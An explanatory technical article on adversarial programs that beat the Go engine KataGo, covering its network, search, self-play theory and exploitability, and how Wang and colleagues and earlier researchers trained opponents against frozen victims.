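# Adversarial Exploits of Superhuman Go Programs and What Search Does in Unfamiliar Positions

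## How KataGo evaluates positions and chooses moves

KataGo is an open-source Go program. David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, released it in 2019, and volunteers have since contributed computing power to train it further. By 2022 it was the strongest publicly available Go program and stronger than any human player. But in 2022 and 2023, researchers trained programs that beat it in almost every game, even though those programs lose to human amateurs. The most effective ones capture a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed loop. KataGo often evaluates its position as winning until about a move before the capture.

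KataGo combines a neural network, which evaluates a position without looking ahead, with a search, which tries out moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The attacks matter beyond Go because they are evidence of how far to trust a neural network in situations unlike those it was trained on, and of how far search can correct its errors.

### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, 361 points in all. Stones never move once placed. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones from the board.

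Two white stones side by side in the middle of the board, with nothing else nearby, have six liberties: two above, two below and one at each end. Suppose Black fills all of these except the one at the right-hand end. If Black also plays there, the white stones have no liberties left and are removed from the board. White can prevent this by playing there first, which extends the group to three stones and gives it three new liberties.

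The capture rule applies to groups of any size or shape. A group of sixty stones with no liberties comes off the board whole, so one misjudged group can decide a game. A cyclic group, whose stones form a closed loop around other stones, has liberties along its outer and inner edges, and the opponent captures it by filling them all.

A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, meaning the opponent cannot capture it. The opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone played in either one has no liberties while the other stays open. A group with only one eye may be captured. The opponent fills its outside liberties first and plays in the eye last, which is legal because the captured stones come off the board before the new stone's liberties are checked. A group that cannot escape capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. When two neighbouring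 groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes, the players race to capture each other's group, and in simple cases counting liberties shows who will win. If each group has four liberties, whoever moves first wins, but if one has four and the other has five, the group with five survives whoever moves first.

In a position called a ko, the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever, so the rules forbid a move that recreates an earlier position. The general form of this ban is called the superko rule. The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under area scoring, each player counts their own stones plus the empty points that only their stones surround, and White adds komi, a fixed compensation for moving second. With a komi of 6.5, Black needs at least 184 of the 361 points to win if the two players divide the whole board between them. White then has 177 points, so Black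 leads by 7 before komi and wins by half a point after it.

Human players usually stop early, agree which stones are dead and remove them, but programs score the board mechanically. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the attacks, used the Tromp-Taylor rules, a compact rule set for computer play, with one change. Before counting, the scorer removes the opponent's stones from any area a player would hold even if the opponent moved any number of times in a row. Other dead stones stay on the board and count unless a player has captured them. KataGo had trained under variants of these rules.

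### The network

The network evaluates a position in one pass, without trying any moves. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a version whose input has eighteen yes-or-no features for every point on the board. They record whose stone is there, whether it has one, two or three liberties, where the last five moves were played, and which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder (an unbroken series of capture threats). Ten more numbers encode the rules, the komi and recent passes. No feature marks a closed loop or counts liberties past three, so the network has to compute these from the stones.

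Most of the network's layers are convolutions, which recompute the features of each point from the three by three patch of points around it. Information about one end of a long group therefore has to pass through many layers to reach the other end. Wu added a few layers that compute averages and maxima over the whole board and feed them back to every point, so that global information, such as who is ahead, spreads more quickly. The program under attack is called the victim, and its network stays frozen while the attacker trains. The main victim is a KataGo network from 2022 with 40 blocks of layers. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of such a network as about 46.6 million parameters.

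Two of the network's outputs matter for play. The policy head gives each legal move, including a pass, a probability of being chosen. The value head estimates the probability of winning from the current position. Other outputs predict the final score, who will own each point at the end of the game, and the opponent's next move.

Wang and colleagues describe the ownership and next-move outputs as training aids that play no part in choosing moves. KataGo does use the score prediction to choose moves. It counts a win as +1 and a loss as −1, then adds a smaller term that grows with the expected margin, so among winning moves it tends to choose the one with the larger margin. Apart from that term, the search uses the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so a position that the value head gives a 99% chance of winning counts as +0.98.

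### One step of search

KataGo's search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are possible continuations. Each visit adds one position to the tree in four stages. In selection, the search starts at the root and chooses a move at each position until it reaches a move that is not yet in the tree. In expansion, it adds the position after that move. In evaluation, the new position gets a number from the network's value head, or from the rules if the game has ended. In back-up, the search uses this number to update the average of every position along the path.

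The selection rule, known as PUCT, decides where all this effort goes. At each position the walk takes the move $c$ with the highest

$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\, P(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of all positions examined so far beneath the move, and $P(c)$ is the move's prior, the probability the policy head gave it before any search. $N(c)$ is the number of visits the move has had so far, and the sum under the square root runs over all moves $c'$ available in the position. The constant $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$, 1.1 in Wu's paper, sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The second term is an exploration bonus that grows with the prior and shrinks as the move collects visits. On the opponent's turns in the tree, the search instead subtracts the bonus and chooses the move that looks worst for the player at the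 root.

As an invented example, suppose a position has had 100 visits. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.30. Its bonus is 1.1 × 0.6 × 10 / 81, or about 0.08, for a total of 0.38. Move B has a prior of 0.05, 4 visits and an average value of 0.28. Its bonus is 1.1 × 0.05 × 10 / 5, or 0.11, for a total of 0.39, so the search visits B next. If that visit leaves B's average unchanged, B's bonus falls to 0.09 and the search returns to A.

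Another move, C, has a prior of 0.001 and no visits. It has no average yet, so KataGo starts it from the value of the position it branches from, minus a penalty of up to 0.2 that depends on how much of the prior the search has already explored. If the search has explored nearly all of it, C starts at about 0.10. Its bonus then has to make up 0.20, which at such a low prior takes about 34,000 visits to the position. A search of a few thousand visits will therefore never look at C, even if it is the only good move.

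Averaging also makes the search slow to react when it finds a refutation. If 99 positions beneath a move have the value +0.98 and the hundredth turns out to be a certain loss, the average drops only to 0.96. It falls further as later walks choose the refutation more often on the opponent's turn.

After using its allotted visits, KataGo chooses a move based on how many visits each candidate received, normally playing the most visited one. With only one visit per move, there is effectively no search tree, so the program plays directly from the policy head and the value head doesn't affect its choice.

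### Self-play training

KataGo started from random play and learned from games against itself, with no human games as data. The current network plays both sides, guided by the search just described, and the results train the next version. The basic loss, the quantity that training drives down, has three terms:

$$L = c_g\, L_{\mathrm{value}} + L_{\mathrm{policy}} + c_{L2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the value head. It is $L_{\mathrm{value}} = -\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the head gave to the game's actual result, so it is large when the head was confidently wrong. The second term trains the policy head. It is $L_{\mathrm{policy}} = -\sum_m s(m)\log p(m)$, where $p(m)$ is the probability that the head gave to move $m$, and the target $s(m)$ is the share of the search's visits that went to $m$. The third term keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small, and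 $c_g$ and $c_{L2}$ are fixed weights.

The policy head learns to imitate the search. Since the search normally plays better than the policy head alone, imitating it improves the policy, which in turn guides a better search. The value head learns to estimate each side's chance of winning from a position when KataGo plays both sides. Its training target is the result of such a game, which may not be the result under perfect play.

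Each game gives the value head only one result to learn from, but it gives the policy head a useful target at every well-searched move. Wu balanced the two kinds of training data by searching most moves only briefly. In the 2019 run, a quarter of the turns got a full search (600 visits, later 1,000) and entered the training data. The rest got a fast search (100 visits, later 200) and were played only to finish the game.

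Two copies of one program could easily play much the same game repeatedly, so Wu added variety to the training games. The search mixes random noise into the priors at the root. Komi, board size and details of the rules vary from game to game. In 5% of games Black gets extra moves at the start; in another 5% KataGo draws between three and ten random moves at some early point and plays the best of them. At 2.5% of positions the game branches to try an alternative move. Wu wanted the network to train on some positions that follow from bad play on both sides and would never come up between strong players. But the unusual moves last only one or a few turns, after which KataGo plays on against itself. None of these methods simulates an opponent that spends a hundred moves steering towards one particular kind of position.

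Wu's 2019 KataGo training run produced 4.2 million games in 19 days on up to 28 Nvidia V100 chips. For the 2022 network, Wang and colleagues count about 57 million games and estimate at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days of computation. A GPU-day is one day of computation on a single V100.

### What "superhuman" rests on

Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 network plays at the level of a weak professional without search, and better than any human with about 128 or more visits per move. They based these estimates on a chain of comparisons using Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player is favored by roughly ten to one.

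The rating estimate starts from ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Wang and colleagues assumed that at 80,000 visits it would beat the best living player at least nine times in ten. The top human rating on goratings.org was then 3845, so they rated ELF at 4245 and its later, final version at 4395. The strongest network in Wu's 2019 paper narrowly beat that final version, winning 239 of 400 games at 1,600 visits a side, and was given the same rating. The 2022 network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against a network of about that strength using 1,600 visits, a gap of 823 points. Raising the older network from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds an extrapolated 834 points. Subtracting both figures from 4395 gives the 2022 network a rating of 2738 without search.

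Each step of this estimate is somewhat uncertain. Wang and colleagues note that 20 wins out of 20 show, with 95% confidence, only that the win rate is at least 83%. They also looked at results from the online server KGS, where a slightly older KataGo network playing without search ranked among players from Europe's top 100. But people play less seriously on KGS than in tournaments, and some may be using programs. The paper's main text goes further and calls the network without search "competitive with top professionals". A rating of 2738 does not support that claim, since the paper places a rating of 3063 only within the world's top 500.

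Search raises the rating steeply. The entry below for 4,096 visits is calculated from a later measurement by Tseng and colleagues, who rated one of their retrained networks at 5017, 107 points weaker than the 2022 network.

| Visits per move | Estimated rating of the 2022 network | Against human players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2738 | weak professional |
| 8 | 3063 | within the world's top 500 |
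| 512 | 4500 | over 600 points above the top player of 2022 |
| 4,096 | 5124 | nearly 1,300 points above the same player |

Wang and colleagues found that rating rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the visits, so each doubling adds about the same number of points, and that stronger and weaker networks follow similar lines at different heights. By the table's figures, though, a doubling adds about 110 points between 1 and 8 visits, 240 between 8 and 512, and 210 between 512 and 4,096. Interpolating between 8 and 512 gives ratings of about 3,780 at 64 visits and 4,020 at 128. The best human's rating lies between these two, which fits the threshold of 128 visits. Later networks need less search. Tseng and colleagues rated KataGo's December 2023 network at 3,951 with only 64 visits, above the 3,877 that was the highest rating any human had reached by May 2024.

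These curves come from games between programs, so only the anchor at the start ties them to human ratings. To check the scale directly, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a different kind of network, rated it near the level of the best humans by the same method, and hired two professionals to play it. The program won two of three games, which is a tiny sample but suggests that the scale is not wildly off. At 4,096 visits, KataGo's margin over human players is so wide that it would still be superhuman if the estimate were off by a few hundred points.

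These ratings assume that playing strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a margin that follows from the other two. Without that assumption, we couldn't use results between programs to estimate how any of them would fare against a human. The assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. It seems to hold well enough in ordinary Go for ratings to be useful, but it doesn't hold for the opponents that Wang and colleagues trained. The best of them would be rated well above 5,000 based on its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, but weaker than an amateur based on its games against people.

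## What theory promises for self-play and for search

An idealised form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and Monte Carlo tree search finds the best move if it runs for long enough, even with a poor network to guide it. Neither mathematical result covers a program that has played a finite number of games and searches a few thousand positions per move, so neither rules out an opponent that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

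### Exploitability

An Elo rating depends on the opponents a player happens to have met. Exploitability depends on the worst opponent it could meet. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it for a game between players 1 and 2. Let $v_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ be the average result for player $i$ when it follows strategy $\pi_i$ and its opponent follows $\pi_{-i}$. The best response to $\pi_i$, written $b(\pi_i)$, is the opponent strategy that makes this result as low as possible. The game value $v_i^*$ is the result for player $i$ when both sides play perfectly. Then

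$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i)), \qquad \text{exploitability} = \frac{\delta_1(\pi_1) + \delta_2(\pi_2)}{2}$$

If a win in Go counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the komi rules out draws, then either Black or White must win under perfect play, though nobody knows which on the full board. The game's values for the two colours are therefore +1 and −1, which cancel. This makes a player's exploitability the average result of its best possible opponent when that opponent plays each colour equally often. Exploitability is 0 for a perfect player and 1 for a player that this opponent always beats.

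If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an attacker that wins 95 of 100 games, split evenly between colours, averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 per game. This proves that its opponent's exploitability is at least 0.90. A trained attacker can only give a lower bound, because a better attacker may exist. Computing the exact figure would mean working through all of Go's roughly $10^{170}$ positions.

Exploitability doesn't always distinguish strong programs from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Perfect play in Go is out of reach, so every Go program probably has losing lines of this kind. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much training an attacker needs to find one.

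Wang and colleagues took a similar view. They recorded how much compute their attackers took to train and run. They also looked for an attacker that loses to some opponent the victim beats, because otherwise a version of KataGo trained for longer would count as an attacker. They expected that self-play had already found the easy exploits and taught the program to avoid them.

### Why idealised self-play works

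The mathematical ancestor of self-play is fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. In each round, each player finds the best response to the average of the opponent's past play and adds that response to its own average.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the best response is paper. After one rock and one paper, paper is still best, since it beats rock and ties with paper. After one rock and three papers, scissors is best. The best response keeps changing, in longer and longer runs, but the averages approach one third for each option, a mixture that no opponent can exploit. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges to unexploitable averages in every finite two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

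In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that answers only its opponent's latest strategy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor every time but never getting stronger.

Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, carried the result over to games that players decide move by move. Leaving out a term for random disturbances that die away, the update for player $i$ is

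$$\Pi^i_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_{t+1})\,\Pi^i_t + \alpha_{t+1}\, b^i_{\epsilon_t}(\Pi^{-i}_t)$$

Here $\Pi^i_t$ is the player's average strategy after round $t$, and $b^i_{\epsilon_t}$ is a response to the opponent's average strategy that is within $\epsilon_t$ of the best possible. The error $\epsilon_t$ and the step size $\alpha_t$ must both shrink towards zero, but $\alpha_t$ must shrink slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity. Setting $\alpha_t = 1/t$ gives the plain average. Under these conditions the average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing theirs alone, which in a two-player zero-sum game means an exploitability of zero.

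The exact version of this procedure updates the strategy at every decision point in the game, in every round. KataGo's 57 million training games, at an assumed 300 moves each, contain about $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ positions, so they leave out nearly all of Go's $10^{170}$. The positions they include are also a biased sample because, apart from the variety that Wu added, self-play reaches the positions that KataGo's own moves lead to. An opponent with a different style leads the game to other positions. Heinrich and colleagues, who also tested a version that learns from sampled games, note that even a finite memory of past games can bias what the learner trains on.

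Nothing guarantees that KataGo's error will approach zero, either. The theorem requires a response that is nearly best against everything the opponent might do, but a network of limited size, trained on limited data, can be very accurate on average and still badly wrong about one class of positions. KataGo also imitates its own search rather than computing a best response, and that search relies on the value head to judge the positions it reaches.

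KataGo also departs from the theory by training against its current version, whereas fictitious play would use the average of all versions so far. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that training against the current version can lead to overfitting. The usual remedy it gives is to keep past versions and draw opponents from them. This would stop a program from cycling through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. It would help less with a weakness that every past version shares, because none of them could exploit it.

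### Non-transitivity

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) split a game into a part that ratings can describe and a part that they can't in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the probability that player $v$ beats player $w$, minus one half. The game is transitive if each player has a rating $f$ such that $\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w)$. It is cyclic if every player's results average to zero over all opponents, so that wins against some are offset by losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game described by such a $\phi$ is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

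Suppose an adversary always beats KataGo, KataGo always beats an amateur, and the amateur always beats the adversary. Each has one win and one loss, so the best-fitting ratings are equal and the pattern is entirely cyclic. If we add a thousand ordinary players who lose to KataGo and beat the adversary, the ratings put KataGo at the top and the adversary at the bottom, and only the result between those two contradicts them. If nobody had trained the adversary, the ratings would give no sign of KataGo's weakness. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point with rock-paper-scissors, where paper looks like the better choice to someone who has seen only rock and paper.

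Self-play relies on the assumption that a new version that beats the last one also beats all earlier ones. This is true in a transitive game but can fail completely in a cyclic one. Go lies somewhere between. Because the game is finite and both players see the whole board, a perfect strategy exists that needs no randomness, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where every fixed choice can be beaten. No opponent can get a better result against this strategy than they would if both sides played perfectly. Any cycle in Go must therefore include imperfect players, but this doesn't establish how good a player must be before cycles stop mattering.

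Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, fade at high levels of skill. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height stands for skill and width for the number of strategies that form such cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, very wide at middling skill, and narrower again towards perfect play.

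"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has the wide part of the top, where strategies beat one another in cycles, by constructing a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Each player gets half the board and encodes an identity number in the order in which it fills its points. Both players then look up the winner for that pair of numbers in a fixed table, and the loser resigns. Nobody would play like this, so the proof shows only that the rules of Go allow enormous cycles.

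The evidence for narrowing near the top comes from samples of players. Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 players per game from standard search algorithms, varying the search depth and random seed, and found the largest cyclic clusters at medium strength. Their Go experiment used a 3 by 3 board. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in human games from Lichess, with the most cycles at middle ratings and fewer among the strongest players. But every player in these samples was trying to play well in general or, in some of the computer samples, to lose, and none had trained solely to beat one strong opponent.

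Wang and colleagues present their adversaries as evidence against the idea that highly skilled play is mostly transitive. The evidence does conflict with that idea, but the conflict depends on how skill is defined. In the strictest version of the spinning top model, strategies fall into layers, every member of a higher layer beats every member of a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. KataGo, its adversary and the amateurs form a cycle, so they would all have to share a layer. Either KataGo is much further from perfect play than its margin over humans suggests, or the layers describe Go poorly. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves treat strict layers as a simplification. They also warned that a learning algorithm trained to beat a given set of opponents may produce a weak, highly exploitable strategy that happens to beat them.

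One training method directly addresses a program's weaknesses by training it alongside "exploiters" that look for them. DeepMind used this method for AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. KataGo's ordinary self-play had no such opponents.

### What the value head learns

A position has a value under perfect play, and it has a value under self-play. If $z$ is the final result for the player to move, and $\pi$ is KataGo's way of playing, these are

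$$V^*(s) = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\,\mathbb{E}[z \mid s, \pi_1, \pi_2], \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}[z \mid s, \pi, \pi]$$

The value head trains on the results of games as they were played, including the players' mistakes. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose method KataGo adapted, gives every position in a self-play game the final result as its training target. If White wins, all of White's earlier positions count as winning, including any in which Black overlooked a capture that would have won the game.

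Self-play normally soon exposes one side's mistakes. If Black finds the capture in some games, White's results get worse, the value head lowers its estimate, and White learns to defend. But two copies of one network have the same weaknesses. When the policy head gives the capturing move a low probability on Black's turn, it may well give the defensive move a low probability on White's turn. White then wins without defending because Black doesn't attack.

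An example with invented numbers shows how this can persist. Suppose one kind of capturable group decides one self-play game in 100,000, or 570 of KataGo's 57 million games, and the attacking copy finds the capture in 1% of these. The owner of the group then wins about 564 of them. A value head that fits this data perfectly gives the owner a 99% chance of winning, though under perfect play the chance is zero. Further training on games of the same kind would only bring the estimate closer to 99%.

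The value head can also be wrong about self-play. In positions that never came up in training, it has no results to go on and must generalise from others. Letting the program play both sides from such a position would help distinguish this error from flaws in the play. If each side wins about as often as the value head predicts, the estimate describes self-play fairly well, and the fault is in how the program plays. If not, the network has generalised badly. Both errors can occur together.

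In small games, a computer can work out the right answer for every position, so we can measure how far a program falls short of perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) used AlphaZero's method to train programs in Connect Four and in Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular bar and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. The programs became strong in self-play but did not routinely match perfect play. Errors in their policy and value estimates could carry over from one version to the next, because the searches that produced new training games relied on those estimates.

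### Search in the limit

Search could in principle correct all this. PUCT's exploration bonus for a neglected move grows with visits to the position, so search eventually tries every move with a prior above zero, then every such reply, and so on down to finished games, where the rules determine the result and the value head no longer matters. As visits concentrate on the best moves for each side, the averages approach the values under perfect play. A proof for a closely related method in *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (2023) also requires priors above zero.

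Reaching the limit can take an enormous amount of search. Much of the theory concerns UCT, a search rule from 2006 that uses no priors and tries every move at a position once before repeating any. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) shows that for a tree of depth $D$, the total loss from visits to inferior branches can reach a tower of $D-1$ exponentials. At a depth of only four, that is $e^{e^{e^4}}$, a number with more than $10^{23}$ digits. This worst case depends on an unfavorable arrangement of results, and a suitably modified UCT does much better. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (Chang, 2024) reports that the modified version's expected error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ simulations, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as much search. Chang calls even this result "dispiriting" and adds that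 in the worst case, the computation needed for UCT-based search depends on the number of possible states.

### A worked example

Suppose KataGo is considering a move that would let its opponent capture a large group in three quiet moves, meaning moves that make no immediate threat. None of KataGo's replies can prevent the capture. The policy head gives each quiet move a prior of 0.05, and the value head rates all the continuations equally until the third quiet move is on the board.

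When all values are equal, PUCT chooses the move with the highest $P(c)/(1+N(c))$, so visits divide in proportion to the priors. Of the visits beneath KataGo's move, one in 20 follows the first quiet move, one in 400 also follows the second, and

$$0.05^3 = \frac{1}{8{,}000}$$

reach the refutation. A search of 4,096 visits, which makes KataGo far stronger than any human, would probably end without looking at it once. With priors of 0.01 the share falls to one in a million. With five quiet moves at 0.05 it is one in 3.2 million.

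Each additional quiet move at a prior of 0.05 thus multiplies the necessary search by 20, so a twentyfold increase in search reaches only one move further into the attack. In ordinary play, the same increase would add about 900 Elo points at the rate KataGo gains between 512 and 4,096 visits, which is 210 points per doubling.

The search also has to find the refutation more than once. Suppose KataGo has two replies that look equally good after each of the first two quiet moves. That makes four lines of play, each with a quarter of the visits, and the search has to find the third quiet move separately in each. When it refutes one reply, it switches to another that still looks good for KataGo. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, identified this switching as one reason the computation UCT needs grows exponentially with the depth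 of the critical moves.

They also calculated how long averaging takes to undo an early mistake. If a position has had $n$ visits with an average value of $v$, and every further visit is a win worth +1, its average reaches $\tau$ after

$$n\,\frac{\tau - v}{1 - \tau}$$

more visits. With 1,000 visits at an average of −0.98 for the attacker, it takes another 5,600, all of them wins, to reach +0.7. In an experiment on artificial game trees, Ramanujan and colleagues planted a shallow winning plan behind one opening move and a trap, with a deep refutation, behind the other. UCT needed about 560 iterations when its first samples favoured the right move and about 3,800 when they favoured the trap.

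The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal values. If the value head rated the position after the first quiet move as dangerous, the search would give that move most of the opponent's visits and find the capture quickly. A low prior does the most harm when the value head is also wrong. If the head rated the quiet move as a mistake by the attacker, the search would find the capture more slowly than with equal values. A move with a prior of 0.05 that looks 0.1 worse than the alternatives gets about 50 of the first 10,000 visits to a position and only about 540 of the first million, because its visits grow only with the square root of the total.

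Timbers and colleagues saw both errors together in a version of AlphaZero that they had trained for Go. Their attacker led it into nearly full boards where passing lost under computer scoring, though human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and given AlphaZero the win. The network gave passing a very low prior, so the move entered the search tree only at the end of the search. The value head then rated it a certain win. In one case further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, but passing already had so many visits that the program chose it anyway. Timbers and colleagues guessed that the network had trained on boards like these only early on and had since forgotten that passing there loses.

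### Search traps

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman studied this kind of failure in chess in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010). They defined a level-$k$ search trap as a position, reached by a player's own mistake, in which the opponent has a forced win of length $k$. An exhaustive search of depth $k+1$ from the position before the mistake always finds the trap. Among positions 47 moves into grandmaster games, counting each player's moves separately, roughly 12% contained a trap of level 5 or less.

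They then let UCT examine as many positions as the exhaustive search had needed. The correct value of a trap is −1. On a board with a level-1 trap, UCT rated the losing move at −0.250 and its preferred move at −0.083, a clear difference. With a level-5 trap, the two values were −0.066 and −0.056. Even when the search started inside the trap and was allowed ten times the effort, the value stayed above −0.15 for traps of level 5 and higher, although some runs did find level-7 traps. UCT searched too deep in the tree, and in the level-5 trap nearly 70% of its exploration went beyond the depth at which the forced win ended.

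This version of UCT finished its lines with random moves. In their later paper, Ramanujan and colleagues replaced those moves with the evaluation function of GNU Chess, an established chess program. UCT improved a lot, but with 50,000 iterations it was still only about as strong as an exhaustive search two moves deep using the same function. KataGo's value head is far better than that function, and its priors keep it from wasting visits on hopeless moves, but they can also make it overlook the one move that matters. Exhaustive search is impractical in Go because, with 200 legal moves at every turn, looking five moves ahead means examining $3.2 \times 10^{11}$ positions.

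In 2010 Ramanujan and colleagues thought that shallow traps were very unlikely in Go, which helped to explain why UCT did so well there. Chess can end abruptly with the capture of one piece, while territory built up over the whole board usually decides a game of Go. Capturing a very large group is an exception, because losing sixty stones and the area they stood on swings the score by 120 points. Three quiet moves by the attacker and the two replies between them make a five-move sequence, as long as the traps that UCT began to miss in chess.

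## Experiments that trained opponents to beat KataGo

Theory leaves open whether KataGo has a weakness that an opponent could find in practice. The direct way to look for one is to freeze the program and train an opponent against it. Freezing helps a great deal, because a victim that never changes is just part of the environment in which the adversary learns. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, expressed this with an equation:

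$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

On the right, $T$ gives the next state of a two-player game after the adversary's action $a_\alpha$ and the victim's action $a_\nu$ in state $s$. The victim draws its action from a fixed strategy $\pi_\nu$, so the adversary can treat the victim's response as part of the environment that $T_\alpha$ describes. Because only the adversary is learning, ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) applies, and its ideal solution is a best response to the victim. The adversary also can't cycle between strategies, as learners can in rock-paper-scissors, because the victim's strategy doesn't change.

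### Earlier attacks on robots and on AlphaZero

Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to beat simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The robots had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps, depending on the game. The runner lost 47% of the time to the blocker trained by self-play. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker for 20 million time steps, rewarding it only for the final result. The new blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner failed to get past.

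To find out why, they hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a constant. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of games, but won 99% of games against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

The researchers also tested whether any strange opponent could beat the runner. A blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of games. Both must have been unfamiliar to a runner trained against competent blockers, so unfamiliarity alone wasn't enough to beat it, and training had to find a particular strange behaviour that worked.

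These robots were not superhuman at anything, though, and a small error in controlling a joint can tip a robot over. A Go program picks from a few hundred separate moves and can search before choosing. It was reasonable to expect a strong Go program to be much harder to attack.

Timbers and colleagues tested that expectation on a replica of AlphaZero. Their attacker had its own tree search, which used AlphaZero's policy head to choose AlphaZero's replies. When they trained it from the start against an AlphaZero using 800 visits per move, it won only about 20% of games. They then began its training against a version using one visit per move and raised the count to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. With this curriculum, its win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published curves as a win rate of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits.

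Before they introduced the curriculum, Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the value head was trained. The stronger version won about 77% of the games between them but was easier to exploit, losing 40% of games to its own attacker while the weaker version lost 20% to its own.

The researchers also tested the method in seven games small enough for a computer to find the exact best response. They computed the opponents with an algorithm that approaches unexploitable play, but stopped it early so that the opponents could still be exploited. The trained attacker achieved about 95% or more of what the best response could. This is good evidence that the method works, though nobody can run the same check in full-sized Go.

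Wang and colleagues could only estimate the strength of this AlphaZero through chains of other programs, because it was proprietary and had never played people or KataGo. One chain put it among the top 300 players in the world, another around the top 100 or higher, and a third slightly above Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to an earlier DeepMind program. After its defeat, one could still argue that a clearly superhuman program would be safe. Beating KataGo with a few thousand visits per move would refute that argument, because KataGo was clearly superhuman at that setting. Its code and networks were also public.

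### How Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries

In the game, the adversary could only place a stone or pass, like any other player. Outside the game, it could run the victim's network on any position and read the outputs, but it had no access to the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

At about the same time, Lan and colleagues gave the attacker more power by letting it add two chosen moves to the board, which made KataGo play badly at under 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that the resulting move history includes a poor move by KataGo on the previous turn, which it would not have chosen. They add that an attacker who can force an opponent's moves has easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

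The researchers call their training procedure victim-play. The adversary plays repeatedly against the frozen victim and trains only on the positions where it was the adversary's turn. Training on the victim's moves as well would teach it to imitate the program it is meant to beat. The adversary's network had six blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40, and used about one forty-eighth as much computation to evaluate a position.

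That network started from random weights. Starting from KataGo's weights would have broken the restriction on access, and might have produced only a better KataGo. But a random player loses nearly every game to a strong one, so it learns very little from the results alone. KataGo's additional outputs help because a network can learn to predict who will own each point of the board even from games it loses.

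The most important change was to the search. In ordinary self-play, a program uses its own network to predict both players' moves, which is sensible because the opponent is a copy of itself. An adversary that searched this way would predict that the victim avoids every trap the adversary's own network can detect. Wang and colleagues therefore used a search that samples the victim's moves from the victim's policy head, while still choosing the adversary's moves by highest PUCT score. The search averages values only over finished games and positions where the adversary is to move, which are the positions the adversary's network has trained on.

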